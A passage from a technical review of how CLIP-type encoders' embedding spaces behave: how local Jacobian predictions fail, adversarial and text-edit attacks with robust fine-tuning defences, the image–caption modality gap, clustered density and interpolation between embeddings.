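If we change an image $x$ by a small amount $\delta$, the encoder's output changes by approximately $J\delta$, where the Jacobian $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of every output coordinate with respect to every pixel value. This approximation is more accurate for smaller changes. *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026) measures how large a change can be before the approximation fails.

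They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, moved each one along 2,048 random directions, and compared the actual movement of the embedding with the predicted one. Their size ratio is

$$r(\eta) = \frac{\text{mean of } \|f(x+\eta u)-f(x)\|^2}{\text{mean of } \|\eta J u\|^2}$$

where $u$ is a direction of length 1, $\eta$ is the distance moved along it, and the means run over the directions. A ratio of 4 means that the embedding moved about twice as far as predicted. They also averaged the cosine between the actual and the predicted movement, to check whether the embedding moved the right way. The departure scale is the smallest $\eta$ at which the size ratio leaves the range from 0.9 to 1.11 or the average cosine falls below 0.9.

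The table gives median departure scales in grey levels, the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. A change of one grey level alters the pixel values by one step in root mean square. Rounding an image to whole steps causes an error of about 0.29 grey levels. The table also includes a looser version of the departure scale, with a tolerance of 50 per cent. The last column is for the direction in which the Jacobian predicts the largest movement.

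| Encoder | Trained on | Random directions, 10% | Random directions, 50% | Most sensitive direction, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | images with captions | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.007 or less |
| ConvNeXt-T | class labels | 0.12 | 0.40 | 0.027 |
| ResNet-50 | class labels | 0.15 | 0.82 | 0.007 or less |
| ConvNeXt-V2-T | images with hidden parts to fill in | 0.15 | 0.74 | about 0.01 |
| ViT-S/16 | class labels | 0.16 | 0.70 | 0.007 or less |
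| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | images with captions | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.007 or less |
| DINOv2 ViT-S/14 | images alone | 0.31 | 1.23 | 0.035 |

In every encoder except DINOv2, the slope along random directions stops accurately predicting the change in the embedding before the change to the input is as large as the rounding error. This happens first in CLIP, at about a third of the scale at which it happens in the supervised encoders.

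This does not make CLIP the steepest encoder in the table. The function $1000x$ is very steep, but it is a straight line, so it never departs from its own slope. The function $0.001\sin(1000x)$ stays between −0.001 and 0.001, yet it departs at $x \approx 0.0006$. In real networks, too, steepness can change greatly with little change in departure scale. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured ResNet-50s that other researchers had trained on adversarial images, using increasingly large attacks. As the training attacks grew, the mean squared movement predicted by the Jacobian fell by a factor of about 1,700, so the typical predicted movement became about 41 times smaller. The median departure scale stayed between 0.20 and 0.23 grey levels.

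CLIP's early departure is also hard to attribute to its loss. CLIP learned from web images with captions, the supervised encoders from ImageNet, and DINOv2 from another collection and from a larger model whose outputs it imitates. SigLIP 2 also pushes mismatched captions away and has the same type of transformer as CLIP, but it departs at 0.17 grey levels, like the supervised networks. (For both caption models, the measurements use the embedding before scaling to length 1, so they include changes in length that cosine similarity ignores.)

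Training on class labels, without negative pairs, is enough to make the slope change quickly. Training reduced the departure scale from 13.2 grey levels to 0.12 for ConvNeXt-T and from 6.9 to 0.16 for ViT-S/16. The departure scale of ResNet-50 was already 0.26 before training, so it could fall much less.

### Larger changes

Beyond the departure scale, the error depends on the direction. Along random directions, the embedding at first moves further than predicted. The median size ratio peaks at 1.3 for ResNet-50 and at 8.0 for CLIP, so CLIP's embedding moves up to 2.8 times as far as its slope suggests. The peaks occur at changes of between 0.66 and 3.7 grey levels. With larger changes the ratio falls, and it drops below 1 somewhere between 4 and 20 grey levels.

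To find out why, Szymkowiak and colleagues traced the path of the embedding in four encoders (not including CLIP). As the image changes, the embedding moves faster and faster, but it also keeps changing direction. At first the increase in speed has the larger effect. Later, movements in different directions partly cancel, so the embedding ends up closer to its starting point than if it had moved at the same speed in a straight line.

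The Jacobian predicts that a change in the most sensitive direction moves the embedding about 130 to 220 times as far as a change of the same size in a random direction. The actual movement falls short of this prediction even for small changes. At 1.17 grey levels, the median size ratio was 0.0006 for CLIP and 0.032 for DINOv2, so CLIP's embedding moved only about 2.4 per cent of the predicted distance and DINOv2's about 18 per cent. For CLIP, that is only roughly three to five times the movement predicted for a random direction.

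A large Jacobian therefore does not prove that a visible change in one direction will move the embedding far. An encoder can still be vulnerable when its embedding moves less than the Jacobian predicts, because an attacker can follow a curved path and recompute the slope along the way. In a test of one such attack on four ImageNet classifiers, the first step changed the predicted label for only 8.5 to 39.4 per cent of images. The attack tended to need more steps when the first step was long compared with the departure scale.

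### Attacks on joint embeddings

In the training experiments, a drop in accuracy under attack could come from a steep encoder or from embeddings that lie close to a class boundary. Attacking the embedding itself avoids this ambiguity. In *Unaligning Everything*, Salman, Shams and Liu (2024) searched for unnoticeable changes to an image that would make its embedding match that of an unrelated text. They report success with every image and text they tried. Their main target was ImageBind, which handles several kinds of data and takes its image and text encoders from an open version of CLIP.

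Two images that look the same can therefore have embeddings that are far apart, and two images with nothing in common can have the same embedding. In the worst case, closeness in the embedding space does not indicate that two images have similar content.

Xing, Zhao and Sebe (2025), in *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back*, tested CLIP on 16 image collections by matching each image to captions that contain the class names. Average accuracy was 61.5 per cent on clean images. It fell to 2.7 per cent when an attack could change each pixel value by at most one step out of 255, and to 0.09 per cent when the limit was four steps. Accuracy is even lower under stronger attacks. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports 62.03 per cent on clean images from 14 collections and 0.05 per cent under AutoAttack with a limit of one step.

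Random noise, by contrast, had almost no effect on accuracy, which was 61.6 per cent when Xing and colleagues changed every pixel value by a random amount of up to four steps. The noise did shift the embeddings. To detect attacks, the team measured this shift relative to the embedding's length and chose a threshold of 0.2 based on clean images, which suggests that a clean image's embedding typically moves by at least that much. A shift of this size apparently barely affects CLIP's accuracy when its direction is random.

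The embeddings of attacked images moved unusually little when small random noise was added to the images, which Xing and colleagues call "false stability". An attacked image's wrong embedding can therefore be more stable than its right one was. They used this to build a defence that needs no training. If an image seems too stable, the defence changes it so that its embedding moves away from where it was. With attacks limited to one step, average accuracy rose to 39.2 per cent and accuracy on clean images fell by 1.8 points, but this assumes that the attacker does not know about the defence.

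### What adversarial training restores and costs

The usual remedy is to continue training CLIP's image encoder on attacked images. Xing and colleagues compared three methods that do this. They trained each one on a small version of ImageNet with one-step attacks and tested it on the same 16 collections.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Attack of 1 step (%) | Attack of 4 steps (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
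| Original CLIP | 61.5 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| Further training on clean images | 55.8 | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| TeCoA | 40.3 | 26.5 | 6.5 |
| PMG-AFT | 42.3 | 28.8 | 7.0 |
| FARE | 51.0 | 20.0 | 1.5 |

TeCoA trains the encoder to match attacked images to the caption of their class. PMG-AFT adds terms that keep the model close to the original CLIP. FARE needs no labels or captions and solves

$$\min_f \sum_i \max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big\| f_{\text{CLIP}}(x_i) - f(x_i+\delta_i)\big\|^2$$

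The inner maximum finds the change, of at most $\varepsilon$ per pixel value, that moves the new encoder's embedding furthest from the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image. The outer minimum trains the new encoder to bring the two embeddings together. FARE's loss is thus a pull term whose positive pairs contain the worst change the training attack can find, which CLIP's own training pairs never did. The loss has no push term, but the frozen embeddings of the original CLIP prevent collapse.

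Part of the drop in accuracy in the table comes from further training on one narrow dataset, since training on clean images alone lowered accuracy by 5.7 points. The rest is consistent with a general trade-off between accuracy and robustness, which *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) describes as a central problem for these methods. Xing and colleagues also found that adversarial training makes the encoder much less sensitive to random noise, and they argue that the encoder loses some of its ability to detect fine differences between images.

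Robust training can reduce accuracy on clean images by much less. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in Both Domains*, tested a larger CLIP model, ViT-L/14, on ImageNet with two-step attacks. The attacks reduced the original model's accuracy from 76.4 per cent to 0.0. With an image encoder trained by FARE, accuracy was 74.7 per cent on clean images and 47.6 per cent under attack. Xing and colleagues used a different model, training data and test images, so the two results do not contradict each other, but it remains uncertain how much clean accuracy is usually lost. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026) reports an average gain in robustness of 6.4 per cent over FARE. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* returns to training on image–text pairs from the web and finds that penalising large shifts in the image embeddings helps to preserve accuracy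 on clean images.

### Small changes to a text

Abad Rocamora and colleagues measure the distance between two texts by counting changed characters. The same CLIP model sorted news articles into topics with 74.4 per cent accuracy, but an attack that could change a single character reduced this to 44.7 per cent. With four or more changes, accuracy was close to zero.

Some of these edits may change the meaning, because a different letter can turn one word into another. For image search, the team therefore excluded edits that create new English words. The original CLIP placed the correct image first for 49.1 per cent of captions. This fell to 37.3 per cent after one worst-case edit and 30.7 per cent after two.

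They then applied the idea behind FARE to the text encoder, training it to pull the embedding of an edited sentence toward the original embedding of the unedited one. As with images, adding these positive pairs supplied much of the missing smoothness. Accuracy on the news task under attack rose to 60.1 per cent, while accuracy on unedited articles fell by only half a point. When both the image and text encoders were robust, image search ranked the correct image first for 48.7 per cent of unedited captions, 45.1 per cent after one edit and 40.2 per cent after two.

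#### Ordinary edits

Tran and Rossetto (2025), in *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders*, edited 190 video search queries to imitate variations that ordinary users introduce, such as typing errors, missing punctuation and different word choices. They used seven CLIP-type models to rank about a million video stills by similarity to each query, before and after the edit.

Their measure of instability is 1 minus the rank-biased overlap of the two rankings. This overlap is a weighted average, over every $k$, of the share of results that the two top-$k$ lists have in common, with a weight that falls by 1 per cent from each rank to the next. Instability ranges from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for rankings with no shared results. The baseline in their statistical model was 0.568, which is high for edits that mostly keep the meaning.

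Paraphrasing a query, replacing its words with synonyms or reducing it to keywords changed the rankings most. Shuffling the keywords made less difference than dropping the other words, so the encoders seem to treat a query largely as an unordered collection of words. Typing errors, punctuation and letter case had smaller effects, but even a full stop at the end of a query changed the results.

To find out whether an effect is out of proportion, Tran and Rossetto define a brittleness index:

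$$B = \log\frac{\text{instability}\times D}{d}$$

Here $d$ is the cosine distance between the embeddings of the original and the edited query, and $D$ is the average distance between different queries. Suppose $D$ is 0.4. If a full stop moves the embedding by 0.01 and causes an instability of 0.2, the index is $\log 8 = 2.1$. If a paraphrase moves it by 0.15 and causes an instability of 0.7, the index is $\log 1.9 = 0.6$. By this measure, changes in punctuation and letter case caused the most instability relative to how far they moved the embedding.

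The index probably exaggerates the contrast. For small movements, cosine distance is proportional to the square of the ordinary distance between the two embeddings. If the ranking changes roughly in proportion to the ordinary distance, halving the movement halves the instability but quarters $d$, so the index rises by $\log 2$. The smallest edits would then have the highest index even if the encoder treated all edits alike. The result for letter case should also be interpreted cautiously, because most of the models convert text to a single case first and so give identical rankings for uppercase and lowercase text.

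When the index is high but $d$ is small, the embedding hardly moved, so the encoder was smooth under that edit and the instability arose in the ranking. Among a million stills, many have almost the same similarity to the query, so a tiny movement can reorder them. Paraphrases are the clearer failure of the encoder, because they move the embedding a long way although the meaning stays about the same.

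The choice of text encoder affected stability. The most stable models included one that encodes text with a large language model and one that uses the robust text encoder from Abad Rocamora and colleagues. Both were still sensitive to rephrasing.

### Coarse shapes and fine detail

Steepness can also depend on what kind of visual detail changes. In *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Chang, Wang and Sun (2025) split images into coarse, middle and fine detail (low, middle and high spatial frequencies). They took two images of different classes and gradually replaced only one kind of detail in the first with that of the second. To get CLIP's average sensitivity per unit of change, they added up the sizes of all the rises and falls in its class score along the way and divided by the total change in the pixels.

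In released CLIP models with ResNet encoders, average sensitivity over five datasets was about twice as high for fine detail as for coarse detail (0.051 and 0.024 for ResNet-50, 0.048 and 0.026 for ResNet-101). Much of the sensitivity to fine detail adds little to recognition accuracy. ResNet-50 reached an average accuracy of 41 per cent with coarse detail alone, and adding fine detail to the other two bands of detail raised accuracy by less than 2 points.

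The result fits the theory that the push amplifies weak, fine patterns, but Chang and colleagues did not measure an encoder trained without negative pairs, so the cause remains open. The difference in sensitivity varies with the images. ResNet-50 was five times as sensitive to fine detail as to coarse shapes on ImageNet-A, a set of difficult photographs, but only 1.2 times as sensitive on CIFAR-10, where ResNet-101 was slightly more sensitive to coarse shapes.

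The ratio of coarse to fine sensitivity also depends on architecture. After further training on CIFAR-10, it was 3.18 for a vision transformer, 1.59 for ResNet-50 and 0.57 for ResNet-101. All three models started from CLIP's contrastive training, so the loss cannot explain the differences.

Chang and colleagues then replaced the activation functions of ResNet-50 with smoother ones during this further training. Sensitivity to fine detail fell from 2.06 to 1.36, and accuracy on clean images rose from 96.0 to 96.7 per cent, but accuracy under one standard attack fell from 41.2 to 26.6 per cent. Smoother activations may give the attacker better gradients, and the attacks were probably weak, since the original network kept 88 per cent accuracy under another attack of the same size. Even so, lower average sensitivity did not protect the network against changes chosen by an attacker.

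### Typical and worst-case changes

Random noise of up to four grey levels per pixel value did not affect CLIP, but an attack that changed each value by at most one level made it fail. The attack was also smaller in root mean square, at no more than 1 grey level, compared with about 2.3 for the noise.

The number of dimensions explains much of this. An image of 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each has $n = 150{,}528$ numbers. A random direction typically has only $1/\sqrt{n}$, or about 1/388, of its length along any one chosen direction. Let $\sigma_1$ be the factor by which the Jacobian stretches the most sensitive direction, and let $\|J\|_F^2$ be the sum of the squared stretching factors over all perpendicular directions. The predicted movement along the most sensitive direction, divided by the typical movement along a random one, is then

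$$\frac{\sigma_1}{\|J\|_F/\sqrt{n}} = 388\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\|J\|_F}$$

If an encoder responded to only one direction, this ratio would be 388. The measured values of 130 to 220 imply that $\|J\|_F^2$ is only about three to nine times $\sigma_1^2$, so the total sensitivity is the same as if the encoder responded equally to between three and nine directions and to no others. Random noise has only a small component along such directions, whereas an attacker searches for them. The same is true of the supervised encoders, so this is not specific to contrastive training.

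The Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest direction at the worst image. With pixel values between 0 and 1, a change of one grey level in every pixel has a length of 1.52. The constant would have to be below 0.066 to guarantee that no such change moves a unit-length embedding by more than 0.1. Two photographs that differ by 60 grey levels are 91 apart, and their embeddings can be at most 2 apart, so the average rate of change between them is at most 0.022 for any encoder. An encoder can therefore have a low average rate of change between photographs and still be very steep in a few directions around each of them.

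The common explanation applies to typical changes, not to images that someone has altered on purpose, so successful attacks on CLIP do not refute it. However, the attacks are evidence against the stronger claim by Pang and colleagues that contrastive training favours a small Lipschitz constant, at least one small enough to protect an ordinary CLIP model.

CLIP's stability under random noise is the kind of smoothness the explanation requires, but it is not evidence that pushing negatives apart produced that smoothness. Testing this would require comparing CLIP with a model trained on the same pairs without negatives, and none of these measurements includes that comparison. The closest substitute is the matched comparison of SimCLR with BYOL, in which BYOL, which uses no negative pairs, kept more of its accuracy on corrupted images.

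## Measurements of trained models: the overall shape of joint text-image spaces

CLIP's embeddings occupy a small part of the sphere, although the common explanation requires them to fill it. *Mind the Gap* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) measured CLIP's embeddings of 5,000 captioned photographs from MS-COCO, a standard image collection, and found an average cosine similarity of 0.47 between two photographs and 0.51 between two captions. If the embeddings covered the sphere evenly, as in Wang and Isola's ideal solution, two random inputs would have a similarity close to 0.

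A crowded space can still have input smoothness, pair smoothness and graded order. It is more likely to lack meaningful in-between points, because a path between two embeddings may cross a region that no real input maps to.

### The gap between images and captions

Image and caption embeddings also lie apart. The modality gap is the distance between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding, and in CLIP it is 0.82. Combined with the similarities above, this gap implies that the average similarity between a random photograph and a random caption is about 0.15. A photograph is therefore usually closer to an unrelated photograph than to an unrelated caption.

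Liang and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the state of the networks before training. They prove that a layer with random weights and a ReLU tends to make its inputs more alike. For example, when two perpendicular unit vectors pass through wide layers of the kind in their theorem, their cosine similarity rises from 0 to about 0.61 after one layer, 0.83 after two and 0.92 after three. A deep untrained network therefore maps all its inputs into a narrow cone. In an untrained ResNet, the average cosine similarity between two embeddings was 0.99, and the cone also appeared when the inputs were random noise. Training therefore has to spread out the embeddings of an encoder that starts close to collapse.

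The direction of the cone depends on the random initial weights. Initialising one architecture 25 times produced 25 different cones. CLIP's two encoders start with different random weights, so their outputs are separate before training begins.

To test what training adds, Liang and colleagues trained two CLIP models from scratch on MS-COCO. With ordinary initialisation, the gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30. In the second model, they first rotated the caption embeddings onto the image embeddings, which reduced the initial gap to 0.04, and training then increased it to 0.75. The gap at initialisation therefore accounts for much of the final gap, but training also produces a gap when there is almost none at the start.

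The algebra of the loss shows why training can leave a gap open. Suppose that every image embedding has a component $h$ along one shared direction and every caption embedding has $-h$. Let the rest of each embedding point along a unit vector, $u_i$ for image $i$ and $v_j$ for caption $j$. Then

$$s_{ij} = -h^2 + (1-h^2)\,u_i\cdot v_j$$

The softmax depends only on differences between similarities, so the constant $-h^2$ cancels. The factor $1-h^2$ has the same effect as raising the temperature from $\tau$ to $\tau/(1-h^2)$. CLIP's gap corresponds to $h = 0.41$, which raises a temperature of 0.01 to 0.012, so in this simplified picture the gap hardly affects the loss.

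Liang and colleagues tested the effect of closing the gap between CLIP's image and caption embeddings by shifting them toward each other and recomputing the loss. At CLIP's own temperature of 0.01, the loss was lowest at the original distance, but at higher temperatures closing the gap lowered it. They reproduced this pattern with six artificial pairs on a three-dimensional sphere, two of which were mismatched so that each image lay closer to the other's caption. Without the mismatch, closing the gap no longer raised the loss. A softer response reduces the penalty for such errors, which may explain part of the effect. It can't explain all of it, because CLIP's learned temperature is at its lower limit, which suggests that training favoured sharper responses overall.

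#### A push between two populations

Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Mechanics of Contrastive Representation Learning*, find another cause in the two-way loss itself. CLIP's push compares images only with captions and captions only with images. Write $p_I$ and $p_T$ for the densities of image and caption embeddings on the sphere. With unlimited negatives and a low temperature, the push on the images is, up to a constant, the average of $\log p_T$ over the image embeddings, and this average splits in two:

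$$\int p_I \log p_T = -H(p_I) - D(p_I\,\|\,p_T)$$

The entropy $H$ is larger when the images are more spread out. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ is larger when the images and captions are distributed more differently. Increasing either one lowers the loss. The formula for the captions is the same with $I$ and $T$ exchanged. When a single encoder handles both inputs of a pair, the two densities are equal and the divergence is zero, so only the entropy term remains.

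The pull counters this separation by bringing each image close to its own caption. If images and captions matched one to one, perfect alignment would make the two densities coincide. But real captions fit many images and vice versa, so an encoder cannot align every pair perfectly and the separation can persist. The proof varies one density at a time, holding the other and the pull fixed, so it shows that the loss can sustain a gap but not how large the gap will be in a trained model.

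An experiment by Cai and colleagues supports the role of inexact pairs. They replaced some MS-COCO training captions with captions of other images that shared at least one object category. As they replaced more captions, the gap widened and image–caption retrieval worsened, with both a ResNet and a transformer as the image encoder. Among released models, however, those with better retrieval did not reliably have a smaller gap.

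The gap between image and text embeddings has little effect on the distances between images, since shifting all image embeddings by the same amount leaves those distances unchanged before rescaling. It also has little effect on classification. Liang and colleagues raised CLIP's accuracy from 90.1 to 90.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 by widening the gap, and from 54.1 to 56.5 per cent on satellite photographs by narrowing it.

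### Off-centre shells

Levi and Gilboa (2025), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, examined the embeddings before the final step that scales them to length 1. The image embeddings form a thin shell around their average, at a typical distance of 7.59 with a standard deviation of 0.44, and the caption embeddings form another. Both shells are stretched more in some directions than in others, so they are ellipsoids. Two of the 512 coordinates are enough to distinguish every MS-COCO image from every caption.

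Both shells are centred away from the origin, the image shell by 0.94 times its typical radius and the caption shell by 1.03 times. Once the embeddings are scaled to length 1, these offsets imply average similarities of about 0.47 between images and 0.51 between captions, the same values that Liang and colleagues measured.

Levi and Gilboa connect the offset to false negatives. A photograph of a common street scene has many near-equivalents in a large batch, so high confidence in one caption is often wrong. An off-centre shell lets the encoder lower its confidence for such images alone, which a single temperature cannot do. Let image $i$ have its own component $h_i$ along the shared direction. The spread of its similarities to the captions is then proportional to $\sqrt{1-h_i^2}$. This factor is 0.87 for $h_i = 0.5$ and 0.6 for $h_i = 0.8$, so the similarities are closer together for an image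 nearer the average direction.

This account predicts that common images lie close to the average and unusual ones further away. Levi and Gilboa measured how common an image is by its average similarity to all the others, which they call conformity. Conformity had a correlation of 0.9998 with similarity to the average embedding, but this is not independent evidence, because averaging an embedding's dot products with all the others is nearly the same as taking its dot product with their average. Their example images are more informative. Those with high conformity show scenes that could be almost anywhere, while those with low conformity show distinctive people or objects.

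They also moved the whole image shell toward or away from the origin and recomputed the loss. Moving it toward the origin lowered the loss for pairs that CLIP matched correctly and raised it for the others, as expected from a sharper response. The total loss was lowest near the shell's actual position, so the trained model is close to a minimum along that one line, although another round of training might have found a different arrangement.

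Because of the offset, the same similarity value means different things in different parts of the space. A common scene is fairly similar to almost everything, so a similarity of 0.6 is less informative for a common scene than for an unusual picture.

### Clusters and uneven density

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Hyperspherical Geometry of CLIP Latent Space*, go further and describe the space as a mixture of clusters. They first whiten the embeddings, which removes the offset and the stretching, and then scale them to length 1. To these vectors they fit a density of the form

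$$p(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k\, C(\kappa_k)\, e^{\kappa_k\,\mu_k\cdot u}$$

Each term is a bell-shaped bump on the sphere with centre $\mu_k$, concentration $\kappa_k$ and share $\pi_k$ of the data. The factor $C(\kappa_k)$ makes the bump's total probability 1. With 500 bumps, individual bumps correspond to recognisable themes, such as fruit or a street with people.

The team compared this mixture model with a single Gaussian, which treats anything far from the overall average as improbable. One test measured how often a caption with common concepts gets a higher probability than one with rare concepts, where 50 per cent would mean no bias. The result was 78 per cent for the single Gaussian and 58 per cent for the mixture. Another test measured how well each model detects images from outside MS-COCO. With the threshold set to accept 95 per cent of MS-COCO images, the single Gaussian wrongly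 accepted 68 per cent of the outside images and the mixture 48 per cent. When the MS-COCO images were limited to those with rare concepts, the figures were 75 and 33 per cent.

These results show that rare concepts have their own dense regions instead of being scattered at the edge of one cloud. The regions may still be connected, because a mixture of 500 bumps can approximate almost any density, including a continuous one with denser and sparser parts. Yu and colleagues also estimated the density from the same MS-COCO validation set they used for evaluation, which may favour the more flexible model. The clusters are consistent with the earlier finding that each CLIP coordinate is nearly Gaussian on its own, since a clustered cloud can have Gaussian coordinates.

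Uneven density also doesn't appear to be a sign of too little repulsion between negative pairs. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *I Know It When I See It*, scored how evenly embeddings of 1,000 ImageNet photographs are spread, on a scale from 0 to 1. CLIP scored 0.465 and DINO, which has no negative pairs, scored 0.717. The two models differ in their training data and much else, but the comparison doesn't support the idea that negative pairs are what makes a space even.

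The training algorithm also affects the shape of the space. In *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents*, Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues (2022) trained a CLIP model with SAM, an optimiser that looks for weights whose neighbours also have a low loss. This drastically reduced the number of directions that the embeddings used, and 319 of the 1,024 dimensions were enough to preserve nearly all the information. The model's evaluation results improved slightly, so an embedding evidently does not need to fill more of the sphere to be useful.

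### How concept hierarchies pass from images to text

Within this uneven space, concepts have a coarse graded order. Nguyen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, tested whether a general concept lies closer to its own subtypes than to concepts on other branches, such as whether "dog" is closer to "labrador" than to "cat". They took the hierarchy from WordNet and represented each concept by the average of its ImageNet images. They counted a violation when a concept on another branch was at least as similar to the general concept as its least similar subtype was, with a small allowance for outliers. The table gives the average percentage of violations for the original hierarchy and for a shuffled one.

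| Representation | Violations (%) | Violations, shuffled hierarchy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 26.5 | 51.0 |
| Untrained CLIP image encoder | 27.9 | 56.8 |
| Trained CLIP image encoder | 2.95 | 32.9 |
| Random vectors | 76.0 | 76.3 |

Much of the order is already present in the pixels, and an untrained image encoder preserves it. Averaging images probably helps, since the average for "dog" includes the images of labradors, but the same would apply to a shuffled hierarchy. The untrained text encoder, by contrast, produced many violations, and the number became low only after training.

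Nguyen and colleagues base their explanation on how people write captions. A photograph of a Labrador may have the caption "labrador", "dog" or "animal", so the caption "dog" accompanies photographs of every breed. In their model, the image embeddings are fixed and training adjusts only the caption embeddings. With a simplified, linear contrastive loss, the best embedding for "dog" points in the direction from the average of all image embeddings to the average of the dog image embeddings.

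Suppose the average embeddings are (5, 2) for labradors, (5, 1) for corgis and (5, −3) for cats, with equally many images of each. The dog average is (5, 1.5), and its cosine similarity to the cat average is 0.67. The average of all images is (5, 0). Subtracting it gives (0, 1.5) for "dog", (0, 2) for "labrador" and (0, −3) for "cat", so "dog" now points in the same direction as "labrador" and in the opposite direction to "cat". The pull supplies the dog average, and the push subtracts the overall average. This subtraction makes the contrast much stronger, but "dog" was already closer to "labrador" than to "cat" before it.

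Nguyen and colleagues prove that, at each concept, the percentage of violations among the captions is at most the percentage of violations and near-violations among the images. They extend this result to InfoNCE when a penalty keeps the caption embeddings small enough, and in simulations the transfer from images to captions also worked with weaker penalties. They take the arrangement of the images as given, so their theory does not explain why training reduced the violations among images from 27.9 to 2.95 per cent.

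### Points between two embeddings

The most familiar evidence for meaningful in-between points comes from unCLIP, the image generator that Ramesh and colleagues built on CLIP. Its decoder is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image step by step, and the team trained it to produce images from their CLIP embeddings. To blend two photographs with embeddings $z_1$ and $z_2$ at an angle $\omega$, they rotate from one to the other:

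$$z(t) = \frac{\sin\big((1-t)\,\omega\big)\,z_1 + \sin(t\,\omega)\,z_2}{\sin\omega}, \qquad 0\le t\le 1$$

Decoding points along this path gives a series of images that combine the content and style of both photographs.

This is weak evidence about the embedding space, because the decoder is trained to produce plausible images whatever vector it receives. In 10 per cent of training steps, it received no embedding at all. A plausible image halfway along the path may therefore be due more to the decoder than to CLIP. Two other results in the same paper illustrate this concern.

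- The team gave the decoder caption embeddings in place of image embeddings. These lie on the other side of the modality gap, where there are no image embeddings, yet the decoder still produced reasonable images. Their quality was lower, with a score of 16.55 on a measure where lower is better, compared with 7.99 when a separate model first converted the caption into an image embedding.
- When a photograph showed an apple with a label reading "iPod", CLIP gave the caption for the apple a probability of 0.02 per cent and the one for an iPod 99.98 per cent. From the same embedding, the decoder drew apples and never an iPod. It used information in the vector that has almost no influence on which caption CLIP selects.

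A stricter test is to encode the decoded image again and check whether it returns to the same point. Yu and colleagues started from the embeddings of 1,000 real photographs. After six rounds of decoding and encoding, the average similarity to the original embeddings had fallen to 0.59. They attribute the loss to drift into the sparse regions between clusters. Moving each embedding toward the nearest clusters before decoding raised the similarity to 0.67. If the embeddings of real photographs drift this far, a plausible picture decoded from an in-between vector is weak evidence that any image has that embedding.

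The off-centre shells suggest that the midpoint between two images is more generic than either image. Two typical CLIP images have a similarity of 0.47 to each other and about 0.69 to the average direction, while their midpoint on the sphere has a similarity of 0.80 to that direction. This fits Levi and Gilboa's complaint that rotation often produces random examples instead of keeping the same object. To fix this, they subtract part of the average before rotating and add it back afterwards. They show that this can change an object's pose while roughly keeping its identity and background, but they give only examples.

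#### Straight and learned paths

Yang and colleagues compared straight paths in CLIP space with learned ones. For each pair of photographs, they trained a small network that compresses DINO features into a space of roughly 6 to 22 dimensions and another that converts points in this space to CLIP embeddings. A straight line in the small space then becomes a curve in CLIP space. They decoded both kinds of path into images for 100 pairs from ten ImageNet classes and used LPIPS, a standard metric, to measure the perceptual distance between consecutive images.

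| Measure | Straight path in CLIP space | Learned path |
|---|---|---|
| Largest visual step (LPIPS) | 0.769 | 0.704 |
| Variance of the visual steps | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| Lowest CLIP similarity of consecutive images | 0.602 | 0.674 |
| Share of user preferences for smoothness (%) | 32 | 68 |

Images along the straight path often stayed close to the first photograph and lacked details of the second, so equal steps in the embedding produced unequal changes in the image. The better path also ran through CLIP space, so the space contains suitable intermediate points off the straight line. Only five people rated the results, and the largest step remained large on both paths. The paths also connect embeddings of image patches, whereas CLIP's contrastive loss acts directly on only one vector per image.

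The same limitation applies to a study of captions by Karris, Flores and colleagues (2025). Stable Diffusion, another image generator, receives each caption from CLIP as a matrix with 77 rows, one for each token position. *Which Way from B to A* points out that the order of the rows does not affect the generator's output, so blending two captions row by row can mix unrelated rows. The team instead matched the rows to minimize the total squared distance between pairs, and obtained smoother series of images. Whether a path between two captions counts as direct depends on the chosen measure of distance.

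#### A curved path

Researchers can also change an image gradually and trace its embedding, which requires no decoding of in-between vectors. *Discontinuous Prior-Mode Sections and the Geometry of Ambiguity in Intrinsic Image Decomposition* (2026) does this with The Dress, a photograph that some people see as blue and black and others as white and gold, changing its colour temperature in 75 steps from 3,000 to 10,000 kelvin. The curvature of the path, which measures how much it turns per unit of distance, peaks at 73, compared with 1 for the most direct path on a sphere of radius 1. The peak is at 6,473 kelvin, almost exactly where the adjustment leaves the photograph unchanged, so the image processing may contribute to it. One unusual photograph is also weak evidence about typical paths.

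A curved path can still preserve graded order. If the embeddings of images of a gradually opening door form a semicircle, each later image is further from the first. But the half-open door's embedding is as far from the midpoint of the straight line between the ends as the closed and fully open doors' embeddings are. Intermediate points would be meaningful along the semicircle but not along that line. Such a space would be continuous everywhere but would still fail the most demanding of the four tests.

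### Different inputs with nearly the same embedding

So far, the concern has been embeddings that change too much or in the wrong direction. They can also change too little. A small Lipschitz constant does not prevent this, because it only limits change from above. To keep different inputs apart, an encoder would also need a lower limit:

$$k\,\|u-v\| \;\le\; \|f(u)-f(v)\| \;\le\; K\,\|u-v\|, \qquad k > 0$$

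A collapsed encoder satisfies the upper limit but violates the lower one for every pair of different inputs. A useful encoder must also violate the lower limit for some pairs, such as two crops of one photograph, so the difficulty is choosing which differences to ignore.

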